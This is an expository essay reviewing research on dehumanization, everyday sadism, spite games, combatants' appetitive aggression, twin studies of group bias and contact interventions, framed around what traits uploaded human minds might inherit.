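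When people harm others for gain, the suffering is a side effect or a means. A robber who shoots a shopkeeper wants the money, and would usually be just as happy if the shopkeeper handed it over and lived. A factory owner who poisons a river wants to save on waste disposal. Thinking about the victims' pain makes the harm harder to do, so it helps not to think of them as having minds. Other people hurt their victims because they enjoy it.

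Harm as punishment is different because the suffering is the purpose. A man who beats his sister's attacker wants him to feel pain and to know why, which makes sense only if the attacker can feel, understand and be guilty. Rai and colleagues go further in *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them*, published in Behavioral Scientist. They say that moral violence emerges only when perpetrators see their victims as capable of thinking and feeling.

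The experiments provide weaker evidence that seeing victims as more human increases moral violence than they do for the main result. Chicago Policy Review's *How Our Perceptions of Victims’ Humanity Increases Some Violence, But Not All* judges the evidence for this claim inconclusive. The experiments found that dehumanization doesn't raise the willingness to punish, but this doesn't show that dehumanization lowers it.

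Critics led by Fincher objected that Rai and colleagues had tested only one narrow form of dehumanization, the denial that victims have thoughts and feelings. In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) defend the narrow definition as a strength. They report that the critics accept the main distinction, which is that ignoring a victim's mind produces an apathy that permits harm for gain, whereas moral violence may require the perpetrator to recognize that mind.

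The Boston results seem to contradict this. Wiping out all Muslims in revenge for a bombing would be punishment, however monstrous, and the people who gave Arabs low ratings were the most likely to approve of it. Both findings can be right if the slider and the experiments measure different things. Someone who moves the slider to the left seems mainly to be calling a group savage and irrational. She can still think its members plan attacks, hate her country and deserve to suffer. Calling people savages may be part of the case for punishing them. The Boston finding is only a correlation, and the bombing could have both lowered the ratings and increased the wish for revenge.

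The distinction matters for any plan to make people, or copies of people, less dangerous. Teaching someone to imagine outsiders' inner lives should make her less willing to exploit them, but it would do little to stop her from punishing those she thinks are guilty, and might conceivably make the punishment more satisfying. Many atrocities involve both exploitation and punishment. For example, one militiaman may burn a village for its land while another does it to avenge a cousin.

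### The readiness and the list

Many people in several countries will openly rate some groups as less evolved than their own, and those who do tend to favour treating those groups more harshly. Researchers still disagree about whether such ratings help to cause atrocities. Experiments suggest that ignoring a victim's mind matters more for some kinds of harm than for others.

The readiness to rate other groups as less evolved looks fairly general. Americans, Britons, Hungarians, Israelis and Palestinians all rated some other groups this way, and Israelis and Palestinians did so to each other about equally during a war. It isn't universal, since many Americans gave Arabs the same rating as their own group, though some may have done so to appear unprejudiced. All of these people live in modern societies where the drawing of the apes is familiar, so we can't conclude from these studies that the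 readiness is inborn.

Some people rate outsiders lower than others do. Americans who agreed with statements such as "Superior groups should dominate inferior groups" gave outsiders lower ratings, with a correlation of 0.42. None of the four standard measures of empathy in the same study was related to the ratings. On this evidence, choosing to copy someone because she is sympathetic and good at seeing other people's points of view would not avoid the tendency. The gap between the ratings people gave Americans and Arabs was also fairly stable. When 57 people took the test twice, four months apart, the correlation was 0.60.

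People learn which groups to place at the bottom, as the Tottenham supporter learned to dislike Arsenal. Hungarians learned their opinion of the Roma in a region that has excluded Roma for centuries, and Americans learned from news, films and wars to rank Muslims below the Swiss. A faithful copy would place the same groups at the bottom, and in time could add biological people to them, just as biological people could add uploads.

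How often the list affects behaviour depends partly on what a person is doing. Harris and Fiske describe earlier work in which white participants' brains showed signs of vigilance when they sorted Black faces into categories, but not when they treated each face as an individual.

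## The bug-killing experiment and other tests of sadism

One militiaman may burn a village for its land, another to avenge a cousin, and a third because he enjoys watching it burn. Psychologists call the enjoyment of others' suffering sadism, and call it everyday sadism when it occurs in people who are not criminals or patients.

Sadism would be a worse trait for a powerful upload to inherit than greed, because a greedy ruler has no reason to hurt people who don't stand in his way, while a sadist wants victims. Defenders of uploads can answer that sadists are rare and nobody would choose to copy one. That is a good answer if sadism is a stable trait of a few people whom a test could identify, but a much weaker one if ordinary people can learn to enjoy cruelty.

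Researchers long studied sadism mostly as a sexual preference or in violent offenders. The American Psychiatric Association put "sadistic personality disorder" in the appendix of its diagnostic manual in 1987, but later dropped it because it was too hard to tell apart from antisocial and narcissistic disorders. Evidence about sadism in other people came almost entirely from questionnaires.

### Muffin, Ike and Tootsie

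In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) set out to observe people choosing cruelty. They told 71 psychology students, nearly three-quarters of them women, that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs. Each student chose to kill bugs, help the experimenter kill bugs, clean dirty toilets or endure ice water.

Students who chose to kill bugs were given a modified coffee grinder and three cups, each holding a live pill bug (a kind of woodlouse) and labelled with its name. The bugs were called Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. The students' task was to drop them into the grinder, force down the lid and grind them up, starting with Muffin. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, but the machine made a convincing crunching sound.

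Nineteen students (26.8%) chose to kill, 19 to help, 24 to clean the toilets and nine to endure the ice water. Before choosing, they had filled in a ten-item sadism questionnaire with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting". The killers had the highest average score. The odds of choosing to kill were roughly doubled for each standard deviation increase in score, after Buckels and colleagues allowed for sex, fear of bugs, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people).

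The quarter of students who chose to kill bugs weren't necessarily sadists. Buckels and colleagues deliberately offered no pleasant or neutral task, because most people would have chosen it. Someone who hates cleaning toilets and doesn't care about woodlice could choose the grinder without enjoying it. Students who were easily disgusted scored no differently on sadism, so squeamishness doesn't explain the result, but indifference to bugs might explain part of it. The link between killing bugs and sadism scores on the questionnaire was also weaker without the controls for sex and fear of bugs, and chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about one time in ten.

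The students' moods afterwards are better evidence of pleasure. Among students with low sadism scores, killing made no difference to reported pleasure. Among those with high scores, the killers reported clearly more pleasure than those who had chosen something else. High scorers who had not killed reported rather little pleasure, and Buckels and colleagues suggest that sadists may use cruelty to make up for feeling little pleasure in everyday life.

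### Working for the chance to hurt someone

In the second study, another 71 students played a computer game against an opponent who was supposedly a student in another room. Whoever pressed a button faster could blast the other with white noise, at a volume they chose, for up to five seconds. The opponent did not exist, and the program always set the opponent's noise to zero, so the players had nothing to retaliate for.

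For 32 of the students, blasting the opponent with noise took no effort. In this group, sadism scores correlated at 0.57 with how loud and long the blasts were, and psychopathy scores correlated about as strongly, at 0.62. Students with high sadism scores also turned the noise up once they had seen that the opponent would not retaliate.

The other 39 students had to earn each blast by counting how often a particular letter appeared in paragraphs of nonsense text, and they could skip both the counting and the blast. In this group, psychopathy scores no longer reliably predicted who would punish the opponent, but sadism scores still did, with a correlation of 0.40. Buckels and colleagues conclude that, of the four personality types, only sadists will work to hurt an innocent person. That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few students, and the result for sadism narrowly missed the usual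 threshold for statistical significance when they entered all four traits in one analysis.

Later studies support the general idea more than the exact claim. Lobbestael, van Teffelen and Baumeister (2019), in *Psychopathy subfactors distinctively predispose to dispositional and state-level of sadistic pleasure*, tested 120 men from the general public with the grinder. Those who scored high on coldheartedness, one component of psychopathy, enjoyed it most and felt least guilty. The instructions suggested that each man put in at least some bugs, so some may have done and said what they thought the researchers wanted. Other psychologists have used bug killing to measure obedience, as *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* explains.

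### Thirteen people and a waterfall

A study from Aarhus University in Denmark avoided both problems, because nobody had to choose between nasty jobs or was encouraged to kill. Young (2022), in *People behave more sadistically when they're bored*, describes how 129 people handed over their phones and watched a 20-minute film in a cubicle. The cubicle also contained three maggots in named cups and a modified coffee grinder that participants could use to shred the maggots. Some participants watched a documentary about the Alps, and others watched a waterfall.

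Thirteen people (10%) used the grinder, and 12 of them had been watching the waterfall. So when people were free to do nothing, far fewer killed than in the Buckels experiment, and nearly all of those who did were bored.

Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues (2020) report this along with eight other studies in *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*. In some of them, people watched a boring or an interesting video online and could change a stranger's pay. If they could either add or take away money, boredom increased cruelty only among people with high sadism scores. If they could only take money away, boredom made even people with the lowest sadism scores take more. They seem to have wanted something to happen, and taking money was their only option.

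An upload that thinks a thousand times faster than the people it deals with would wait the equivalent of days for every reply. Whether that would bore it depends on what company it had and what it had to do, which nobody can know in advance.

### A short-lived pleasure

The pleasure seems to depend on the victim's pain. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight studies with 2,255 participants. People with higher sadism scores were more aggressive, both to people who had provoked them and to people who had not, even after the researchers accounted for general aggressiveness and impulsivity. They also felt better while being aggressive, which explained much of the link between sadism and aggression. But they felt better only if they believed the target had suffered.

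Afterwards they felt worse. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Chester calls the pleasure "a flash in the pan" that gives way to anger and sadness. He suggests that sadists may then look for another victim, as some drinkers treat a hangover with another drink. If he is right, a sadist would not tire of cruelty. But the studies measured mood around single acts and did not follow anyone from one victim to the next.

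Chester's brain-scanning work adds a little evidence. ISRA's *Do People Hurt Others Because It Feels Good?* reports that people who retaliated more aggressively against someone who had repeatedly provoked them had more activity in their brain's reward areas. People who held that activity in check were less aggressive. But this was revenge on a provoker, which many people enjoy without being sadists.

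### What the questionnaires measure

All the findings about sadists depend on questionnaires, which critics have faulted in several ways. Most obviously, someone who enjoys hurting people has good reason not to tell a psychologist. People with high scores also don't always behave cruelly in the laboratory, as Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer (2023) found in their review of recent research, *Sadism and Personality Disorders*.

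The sadism scales may also fail to measure a trait separate from psychopathy. Scores for the two typically correlate at about 0.58. One team found that a single trait explained people's answers to both sets of questions almost as well as two traits did, and argued that sadism and psychopathy are the same thing. Another team found that general nastiness explained much of the variation in answers, but that pleasure in hurting people was a distinct component. Some of the overlap may come from similar questions appearing in both scales.

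In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, people read short stories about harm to somebody's feelings. Their scores on a standard scale of everyday sadism were weakly linked (0.13) with enjoying the stories. That link disappeared when the researchers took account of a new scale of "affective sadism", designed to capture how people feel about others' pain. The everyday scale still predicted how willing people were to cause such harm. It may therefore be better at finding people who would hurt others than people who would enjoy the harm.

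The first matters more when choosing whom to copy, but a candidate could lie on either scale, so a measure that does not rely on answers would be more useful. *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* reports that people with high sadism scores startle less, and that unpleasant pictures, which make most people jumpier, hardly affect them. This is a difference between groups, so using it to screen individuals would misclassify many of them.

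### Paying to destroy a stranger's money

Economists have studied whether people will hurt a stranger when they have nothing to gain, rather than which people are sadists. In the joy-of-destruction game, which Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh introduced in *The pleasure of being nasty*, two anonymous players each receive some money and decide whether to destroy some of the other's, for no financial gain.

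Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of these experiments, write down what a player might get out of it. In a slightly simplified form, the value to her of her decision is

U = (E − cd − L) + s + αd + βDd + rd

where d is 1 if she destroys and 0 if she does not. E is the money she starts with, c is what destroying costs her, L is what the other player destroys of hers and D is the damage she does. The term s stands for her feelings about who ends up richer, α for the satisfaction of the act itself, β for her satisfaction from each unit of damage, and r for her wish to hit back at someone who has harmed her or who she thinks will. A player who cares only about money has only the part in brackets, so she never pays to destroy.

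A sadist has a positive α or β. To measure that, experimenters have to get rid of the other motives. Equal starting sums leave nothing to envy. Playing once rules out revenge for an earlier round, and if only one player can destroy, she has nobody to fear. Jeon and Mago report very different rates of destruction from one version to the next:

| Version of the game | Rate of destruction |
|---|---|
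| Several rounds, no cost, the victim knows who did it | 8.5% |
| Several rounds, no cost, the victim may blame chance | nearly 40% |
| One round, at a cost, the victim knows who did it | 10% |
| One round, at a cost, the victim may blame chance | 25.8% |
| A first-strike game in which both players can strike | about 50% in one study, 77.8% in another |
| The same first-strike games when only one player can strike | 4% and 0% |
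| Other games in which only one player can destroy | 11% and 15.5% |

People destroy much more when they can hide it. In the second and fourth versions, the computer might wipe out some of the victim's money at random, so the victim could not tell whether a person was to blame. Abbink and Herrmann's *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009) interprets the increase in destruction as a fall in the moral cost of being nasty. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, Bauer and colleagues found that destruction also rose, from about 4% to 13%, when people decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the decision to them.

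Fear also explains much of the destruction. In the one-round game with random losses, 56.3% of the players who destroyed money expected the other player to do the same. The other 43.7%, about 11% of all players, destroyed a stranger's money at their own expense without expecting an attack. That is close to the rates in the last row of the table, where players had nothing to fear. The similarity may be partly luck, since the games differ in cost and setting, and hardly anyone in the first-strike games attacked without a threat.

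Some of the 11% may not be sadists. Giving both players the same starting sum removes envy, but destroying the other player's money still puts the destroyer ahead, and the boys in Tajfel's experiments gave up money to get ahead. Others may have acted out of curiosity or boredom. Abbink and Sadrieh had their students rate magazine advertisements between rounds, partly to keep them from being bored, but other experimenters may have been less careful.

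Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed something in about 30% of cases. This figure overstates sadism because it includes games with revenge and rivalry. The rate was 60% in games built around feuds, and 14% in games where players punished one another for their part in a shared project. People destroyed less when others were watching. The researchers did not find that journals favour the more shocking results, which would have inflated the figure.

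Poverty also seems to matter. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes studies in which people destroyed more in Namibia than in Ukraine, and more in drier parts of Namibia than in wetter parts. A short-lived change in the body may reduce spite. *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects* cites a study in which a hug reduced spiteful play.

### When the victim is a rival

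Karakostas and colleagues found that people destroyed more of outsiders' money in the 51 studies closest to the original game. In an experiment described by Jeon and Mago, more than 400 Americans could reduce another person's income at no cost or risk to themselves. About 11.5% did so when they knew nothing about the person. Both Democrats and Republicans destroyed more when they learned the person's party, and the increase was larger among Democrats. In a separate study, Clinton voters were especially spiteful to Trump supporters, while Trump voters were more spiteful overall but made no distinction between the parties.

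These players may have wanted to punish people whose views they blame for something, and the games can't separate that motive from enjoyment. Brain scans can separate them a little better. Tania Singer and colleagues reported in 2006 that men who watched someone receive painful shocks showed a weaker empathic response if that person had cheated in an earlier game. Reward areas of their brains also became more active, especially in men who said they wanted revenge. The women's empathic response did not fall in the same way.

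Mina Cikara and colleagues published a study in 2011 of devoted fans of the Boston Red Sox and the New York Yankees, two baseball teams with an old rivalry. Reward areas in the fans' brains responded when the rival team failed, even against a third team, when the failure did not directly help the fan's own side. Fans with a stronger response said they were more likely to heckle, threaten or hit a rival supporter. However, the researchers did not test whether the fans would hit anyone, and watching a team lose a play is very different from watching someone suffer.

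Schadenfreude, or pleasure at a rival's misfortune, is milder than sadism because someone or something else does the harm. Parton and Chester (2022) gave 322 students questionnaires on both and concluded that sadism is best seen as the part of schadenfreude most closely tied to anger and physical aggression. If so, sadists feel an extreme form of a very common emotion. It is still unclear what turns the feeling into an act.

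### Former fighters

Laboratory tests of cruelty use woodlice, noise and small sums of money. The psychologists Thomas Elbert, Roland Weierstall and their colleagues instead interviewed people who had killed. They use the term appetitive aggression for violence that the perpetrator finds thrilling in itself, without needing to defend himself or expecting a reward such as money or status.

Former child soldiers have said that violence frightened them at first, but with repeated experience came to seem normal and then exciting, according to earlier research that *Growing up in armed groups*, a study from the Democratic Republic of Congo, summarizes. *Treating Traumatized Offenders and Veterans by Means of Narrative Exposure Therapy* says that initiation rites and the dehumanization of the enemy can break down the moral standards that restrain fighters, and that violence can then become appealing.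 It refers to similar reports from more than 1,600 former combatants and child soldiers in several parts of the world.

The experience occurs in more than one kind of war. *Appetitive Aggression as a Resilience Factor against Trauma Disorders*, a study of German veterans of the Second World War, describes it as well known to most combatants, and quotes a soldier for whom combat was "like the first time you go deer hunting". It also calls the lust to kill a biological predisposition of men. But *Appetitive Aggression in Women*, a comparison of female and male fighters, found that women can experience it too. It probably depends more on how much violence a person has committed than on their sex.

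Köbach, Schaal and Elbert (2015) interviewed 213 former members of armed groups in eastern Congo for *Combat high or traumatic stress*. Those who had committed more violence enjoyed it more but did not have more symptoms of traumatic stress. *Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress*, a replication with former combatants in Burundi, found the same pattern, which its title describes as causal.

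Interviews after a war can't establish that committing violence teaches people to enjoy it. People who enjoyed violence from the start may have committed more of it and stayed longer with their armed group. Those who have done terrible things may also prefer to remember them as thrilling. Still, the fighters' accounts of fear turning into excitement support the idea that people learn to enjoy violence, and so does one small experiment. Researchers told some people to grind one bug at first and others to grind five, and Lobbestael and colleagues report that those who began with five felt better afterwards. Because the researchers decided how many bugs each person killed, the difference could not come from sadists choosing to kill more. However, the difference between killing one bug and killing five is very small, and killing bugs is very different from killing people.

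Buckels and colleagues looked for people who already had an appetite for cruelty when they entered the laboratory. Elbert, Weierstall and colleagues found an appetite that many fighters seem to have acquired in war. Most of these fighters might never have developed it in peacetime, and a test given before the war might have found nothing wrong with them.

### Why would anyone enjoy it?

In *Cruelty's rewards* (2006), the psychologist Victor Nell proposed that the enjoyment of cruelty comes from hunting. Predators need to find the chase and the kill exciting, or they would give up too soon. In his view, our ancestors came to find the sight of blood and the sounds of a dying animal exciting because food followed, and people later came to feel the same excitement when hurting one another.

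The soldier's comparison with deer hunting fits this account, but it is only a comparison. Chester's finding that sadists lose their pleasure if the target doesn't suffer fits the account badly, because a hunter needs meat and gets it just as well from a quick death as from a slow one. Activity in the brain's reward areas doesn't help decide the matter, since Chester himself likens it to the effect of eating chocolate.

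Cruelty might instead have helped people gain rank. Someone who humiliates a rival in public shows that he can do so safely, and if rank brought more food or more mates, a taste for humiliating people could have spread. Nell thought cruelty came to serve this purpose too. Sadism questionnaires include statements about dominating others through fear, but this is weak evidence because researchers chose the statements. The results of the games are evidence against the idea, since players destroy more when they can hide it than when the victim will know, and secret cruelty can't raise anyone's rank.

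Deterrence is a similar idea. If a band is known for torturing its prisoners, its neighbours may leave it alone, and armed groups do use violence partly to keep up their reputation. But a group can frighten its neighbours through calculation alone, so deterrence does not explain why individuals should enjoy cruelty. Secrecy also counts against deterrence, though less than it seems to, because a taste for cruelty that evolved because it was useful in public might remain when people are alone with a computer, as a taste for sugar remains when food is plentiful.

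None of the three accounts has decisive evidence. Enjoyment of cruelty may even be a by-product of a general liking for excitement and for having an effect on things. The boredom studies fit that possibility rather well.

### How common is it?

Lobbestael and colleagues report that about 7% of students show everyday sadism. The figure comes from a 2004 conference paper about Irish students, so it is weak evidence about humanity as a whole, and some sadists will have denied their sadism. An estimated 2% to 5% of people get sexual pleasure from inflicting pain, but that is different from everyday sadism, and the recipient may welcome the pain.

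Behavioural experiments found similar rates. One in ten people ground maggots when they were free not to, and in the games where players had nothing to fear, 0 to 15.5% of them destroyed a stranger's money. A reasonable guess is that 5 to 10% of young adults in rich countries will hurt someone or something for enjoyment in ordinary circumstances, though the true share could easily be half or double that. Sadism scores have no natural cutoff, so any percentage depends on where the researcher sets one. The share may also differ among people who seek power.

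People who score high on sadism tend to be less agreeable, conscientious and honest, and more easily bored. The studies have drawn mostly on young, educated people from a few countries, so they provide little evidence about older people or most of the world. Women are overrepresented among the students studied, and men among the offenders.

### Where the enjoyment lies

Everyday sadism seems to be mainly a personality trait, since questionnaire scores predict behavior in quite different tasks and are associated with a weaker startle reflex. A faithful copy of a sadistic person would enjoy cruelty as much as the original did.

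Destruction in the games depends mostly on the situation. The chance to hide it, the presence of others, fear and boredom can raise it several times over in people who would otherwise leave a stranger's money alone. Distance may have a similar effect, and an upload would do nearly everything from a distance. In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, people operated a machine that seemed to crush ladybirds, and they felt less bad about it when they were further away.

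Many people are disposed to enjoy a rival's pain, but they learn who their rivals are, as a Yankees fan learns to see the Red Sox as the enemy. The role of bodily state has the least evidence, a single study of a hug, although the fighters also describe arousal.

The fighters' enjoyment seems to be learned, but it presumably depends on a capacity that many people have and few discover. A copy of a veteran made after the war would already have this enjoyment, while a copy made before the war would have only the capacity and would need to live through something like a war to discover it.

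## Twin studies and mixed football teams: how far group bias can change

If war can teach people to enjoy cruelty, other experiences might teach them to be fairer to outsiders. A faithful emulation would start with its original's group bias and, unless engineers edited its brain directly, could lose that bias only in the ways people do. Twin studies find that group bias is partly genetic, but they show much less about whether it can change than people often assume.

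### Two kinds of twins

Identical twins have almost the same genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes are the most likely reason.

Lewis (2011), in *Origins and structure of social and political attitudes*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the arithmetic. Researchers divide the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1. A is the share that goes with genetic differences, which is the heritability. C is the share that goes with whatever twins in the same family have in common, such as their parents' income and opinions. E is the share that goes with everything else, including different friends, jobs and spouses. The correlation between twins should then be

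identical twins: r₁ = A + C

fraternal twins: r₂ = ½A + C

Subtracting r₂ from r₁ leaves half of A, so A = 2(r₁ − r₂). C is then r₁ − A, and E is 1 − r₁.

*The Temporal Stability of In-Group Favoritism Is Mostly Attributable to Genetic Factors* (Lewis and Bates, 2017) used a survey that asked American adults how closely they identified with their ethnic group, how much they preferred its members' company and how important they thought it was to marry within it. The answers of identical twins correlated at 0.47 and those of fraternal twins at 0.23. This gives A = 2 × (0.47 − 0.23) = 0.48, C = 0.47 − 0.48 = −0.01, effectively zero, and E = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The model that Lewis and Bates fitted to the full data gave similar values of 0.46, 0 and 0.54. With this many twins, a heritability anywhere from 0.19 to 0.55 would fit.

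Just under half of the differences between these Americans in ethnic favouritism were therefore associated with genetic differences, and almost none with the family they grew up in. This is surprising if we expect children to learn their loyalties from their parents. Family may matter more for religion, where the estimated share for family environment (C) was 0.17, although the data were also compatible with zero.

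E also includes measurement error. If a twin answers "somewhat" on Monday but would have answered "very" on Tuesday, that inconsistency makes the twins look less alike.

The method assumes that families do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. Identical twins are more likely to share a bedroom and wear the same clothes, and they stay in closer touch as adults. Lewis replies that this matters only if sharing a bedroom makes people's opinions more alike. He cites a test which found that identical twins whose parents wrongly thought they were fraternal were as similar as other identical twins. That test is less reassuring for attitudes than for height, because adult twins who talk every week could easily influence each other's views about immigrants. If identical twins talk more, the method will count some of that influence as genetic.

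### Loyalty and dislike

Lewis and Bates had already used this survey in their 2010 paper *Genetic Evidence for Multiple Biological Mechanisms Underlying In-Group Favoritism* to ask whether people have one general tendency to favour their own group or a separate tendency for each kind of group. From the answers of 957 pairs of twins, they estimated heritabilities of 41% for religious favouritism, 47% for ethnic and 39% for racial.

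They then compared three statistical models, one with only a general tendency, one with only separate tendencies, and one with both. Only the model with both fitted the data. The general tendency accounted for 69% of the variation in ethnic favouritism, 35% in religious favouritism and 21% in racial favouritism. People's scores for the three kinds of favouritism correlated at only 0.31 to 0.38, so how strongly someone favours her own ethnic group is only a weak guide to how much she favours her religion or her race.

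Experiences that made one twin favour their religion more also tended to make them favour their ethnic group less. Lewis suggests that religious teaching may encourage ethnic tolerance, or that religion may have become the more important group. In the second case, they would still have had an in-group, but with different members.

None of these questions was about hostility. *Distinct Heritable Influences Underpin In-Group Love and Out-Group Derogation* (Lewis, Kandler and Riemann, 2014) measured patriotism, nationalism and prejudice in adult German twins. It treated patriotism as love of one's own group and prejudice as dislike of other groups, and found that the genetic influences on the two were independent. Nationalism shared some genetic influences with patriotism and others with prejudice.

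This agrees with the token games, in which most people helped their own side without wanting to hurt the other. It also means that someone choosing whom to copy could avoid hostile people without avoiding loyal ones. But the study covered one country, relied on questionnaires people filled out about themselves, and did not identify any genes. "Independent" describes a statistical pattern in their answers.

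Twin studies have since covered related traits. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* estimates a heritability of 30% for social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to dominate others, which was associated with low ratings of outsiders on the Ascent of Man scale. Shared upbringing accounted for only 2% of the variation. For right-wing authoritarianism, which combines obedience to leaders with attachment to traditional norms, genes accounted for 32% and shared upbringing for 30%, so families do seem to pass on some political attitudes by raising children. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, studied both traits in 1,440 German families and included the twins' parents and non-twin siblings. Adding relatives helps because data from twins alone cannot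 separate the effects of upbringing from those of genes that work in combination.

Fieder and Huber (2021), in *Fertility Outcomes, Heritability and Genomic Associations of In-Group Preference and In-Group Marriage*, looked at DNA directly, using about 50 polygenic scores, each of which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The participants were several thousand white Americans, mostly people who left Wisconsin high schools in 1957 and their siblings. Scores that predict religious behaviour were also associated with favouring one's own religion, but no score was associated with the importance people gave to their ethnic and national identity. Other researchers had built the scores to predict other things, such as religious behaviour and smoking, so the missing association is weak evidence that genes have no effect on the importance people give to these identities.

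Fieder and Huber also ran a twin analysis and got heritabilities of 19% to 46% for single questions about religion, ethnicity and race. This doesn't independently confirm Lewis and Bates's findings, because both pairs of researchers analysed the same American survey.

### Why a heritable trait can change

Heritability describes the differences between people in one population under the conditions they live in. Height is highly heritable, yet people in many countries are much taller than their great-grandparents, mainly because they were better fed and healthier as children. Nearly everyone grew taller, and the children of tall parents still tended to be taller than their classmates.

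Conversely, few traits depend more on genes than the number of legs a person has, but its heritability is close to zero. Almost everybody who has fewer than two legs lost one in an accident or to disease. In the formula, A is the share of the differences between people that comes from genes, so it is zero where genes cause no differences.

Twin studies look at why people differ, so they would miss a readiness to divide people into "us" and "them" if everybody has it. The figures of around 40% are for how strongly people favour their own group, which varies. Neither these figures nor a figure of zero could show whether the readiness itself is inborn or learned.

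In their 2017 paper, Lewis and Bates studied change directly, using a survey that had questioned the same twins in 1996 and 2006. The twins' overall favouritism scores in the two years correlated at 0.67, so most people kept roughly the same rank. Genetic differences accounted for about 74% of that stability. Changes came almost entirely from experiences that twins did not share, or from measurement error.

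Lewis and Bates stress that attempts to reduce prejudice can still work, since people's scores did change. They add that some of the change may have been temporary, with people later returning to their usual levels. The ranking also doesn't show whether the average changed. Among the identical twins, average racial favouritism fell from 8.8 to 8.1 on a scale of 3 to 12, while ethnic favouritism rose from 5.9 to 6.3. These shifts are small and may partly reflect who dropped out, since about a quarter fewer twins answered the second time.

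Heritability matters less for an upload than it might seem, because engineers would copy the person's brain, including all of its favouritism, whether that came from genes or upbringing. The ten-year correlation is more useful because it suggests that a candidate's bias today is a fair guide to their bias in ten years, at least in an ordinary human life.

### Falling bias, and a reversal

Average attitudes can shift much faster than genetic change could explain. The largest record comes from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take tests of bias. In 2022, the psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji published an analysis of more than seven million tests that Americans took between 2007 and 2020. In some tests, people stated which group they preferred. Others measured implicit bias by timing how quickly people sorted, for example, Black and white faces together with pleasant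 and unpleasant words.

The preferences that people admitted to weakened for all six subjects covered: sexuality, race, skin tone, age, disability and body weight. Within fourteen years, implicit bias fell by 65% for sexuality, 26% for race and 25% for skin tone, but hardly changed for age, disability or weight. The volunteers were not a representative sample of Americans, and psychologists disagree about how well the timed tests predict behaviour. Still, a general softening towards everybody would not explain why implicit bias fell so much against gay people but hardly changed against old people.

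Some of that change has since reversed. Charlesworth and the psychologist Eli Finkel reported in 2025 that anti-gay bias had risen by around a tenth since 2020, most of all among young adults. It is still far below its 2007 level, but the rise shows that the earlier decline was not necessarily permanent. Similarly, a copy of a person made in 2020 would not necessarily have kept the attitudes that person held that year.

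Schooling might reduce hostility, since people with more education tend to score lower on authoritarianism. Petrova (2026), in *How a twin study untangled the surprising roots of authoritarian political beliefs*, reports twin research that found schooling may cause part of this link, but most of it has another explanation.

### Three extra players

Another candidate is contact between groups. According to the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954, meeting members of another group reduces prejudice if the two sides cooperate, have equal status, share a goal and have the support of their authorities. A mixed football team can meet all four conditions.

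Salma Mousa's *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020) tested the idea under difficult conditions. In 2014 the Islamic State drove about 100,000 Christians from their homes in northern Iraq, and many of them believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped the group. Mousa's team recruited 42 amateur Christian teams in two cities and organized leagues that lasted two months. Every team had to accept three extra players, about a quarter of the squad, and was randomly assigned either three Christians or three Muslims. The newcomers were equally skilled, and league rules gave them about the same playing time. Random assignment prevented the more tolerant players from choosing to have Muslim teammates. Such self-selection is the problem with comparing people who already have friends in the other group with people who don't.

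Mousa mostly measured what the Christians did afterwards:

| What the Christian players did | Effect of having Muslim teammates |
|---|---|
| Agreed to join a mixed team next season | 13 percentage points more likely |
| Voted for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize | 26 points more likely |
| Trained with Muslims at least once a week, six months later | 49 points more likely |
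| Went to a dinner and dance with Muslim players and their families | No detectable effect |
| Used a voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mainly Muslim city | No detectable effect |

The training result is the most impressive, since the leagues were long over. 15% of the mixed teams went on to recruit more Muslim players, so players weren't only keeping the same teammates. The prize vote also shows that the goodwill extended to Muslims on other teams in the league.

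Mousa found no sign that the effect reached Muslims outside the league. Having Muslim teammates also did not make Christians more comfortable with Muslim neighbours or less likely to blame Muslims for what had happened to them. It did make them more likely to agree that dividing Iraq into ethnic and religious groups was arbitrary, so they could accept a general principle of unity and remain wary of Muslim neighbours.

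The comparison is a little unfair, because voting for a player takes almost no effort, while the restaurant was a 40-minute drive away in a city that Christians had fled. A modest improvement in feelings towards strangers might not have been enough to persuade anyone to make the trip. Mousa also found that Christians on mixed teams that reached the final became more tolerant of Muslim strangers. She had not planned that analysis, and few teams reach a final, so the finding is tentative and needs further research.

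For example, a Tottenham supporter may lend money to the Arsenal supporter at the next desk and still sing songs mocking his club on Saturday. She has made an exception for him, and she could make many more without changing her attitude to Arsenal supporters in general.

### Four hundred experiments

Mousa's experiment is much more demanding than most research on reducing prejudice. A 2021 review by Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues covered 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019. About three-quarters tested brief, light interventions, such as reading a story or imagining a conversation with an outsider, and it is unclear whether their effects last. Paluck and colleagues also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, which would make the methods look more effective than they are. The most ambitious studies often found limited effects.

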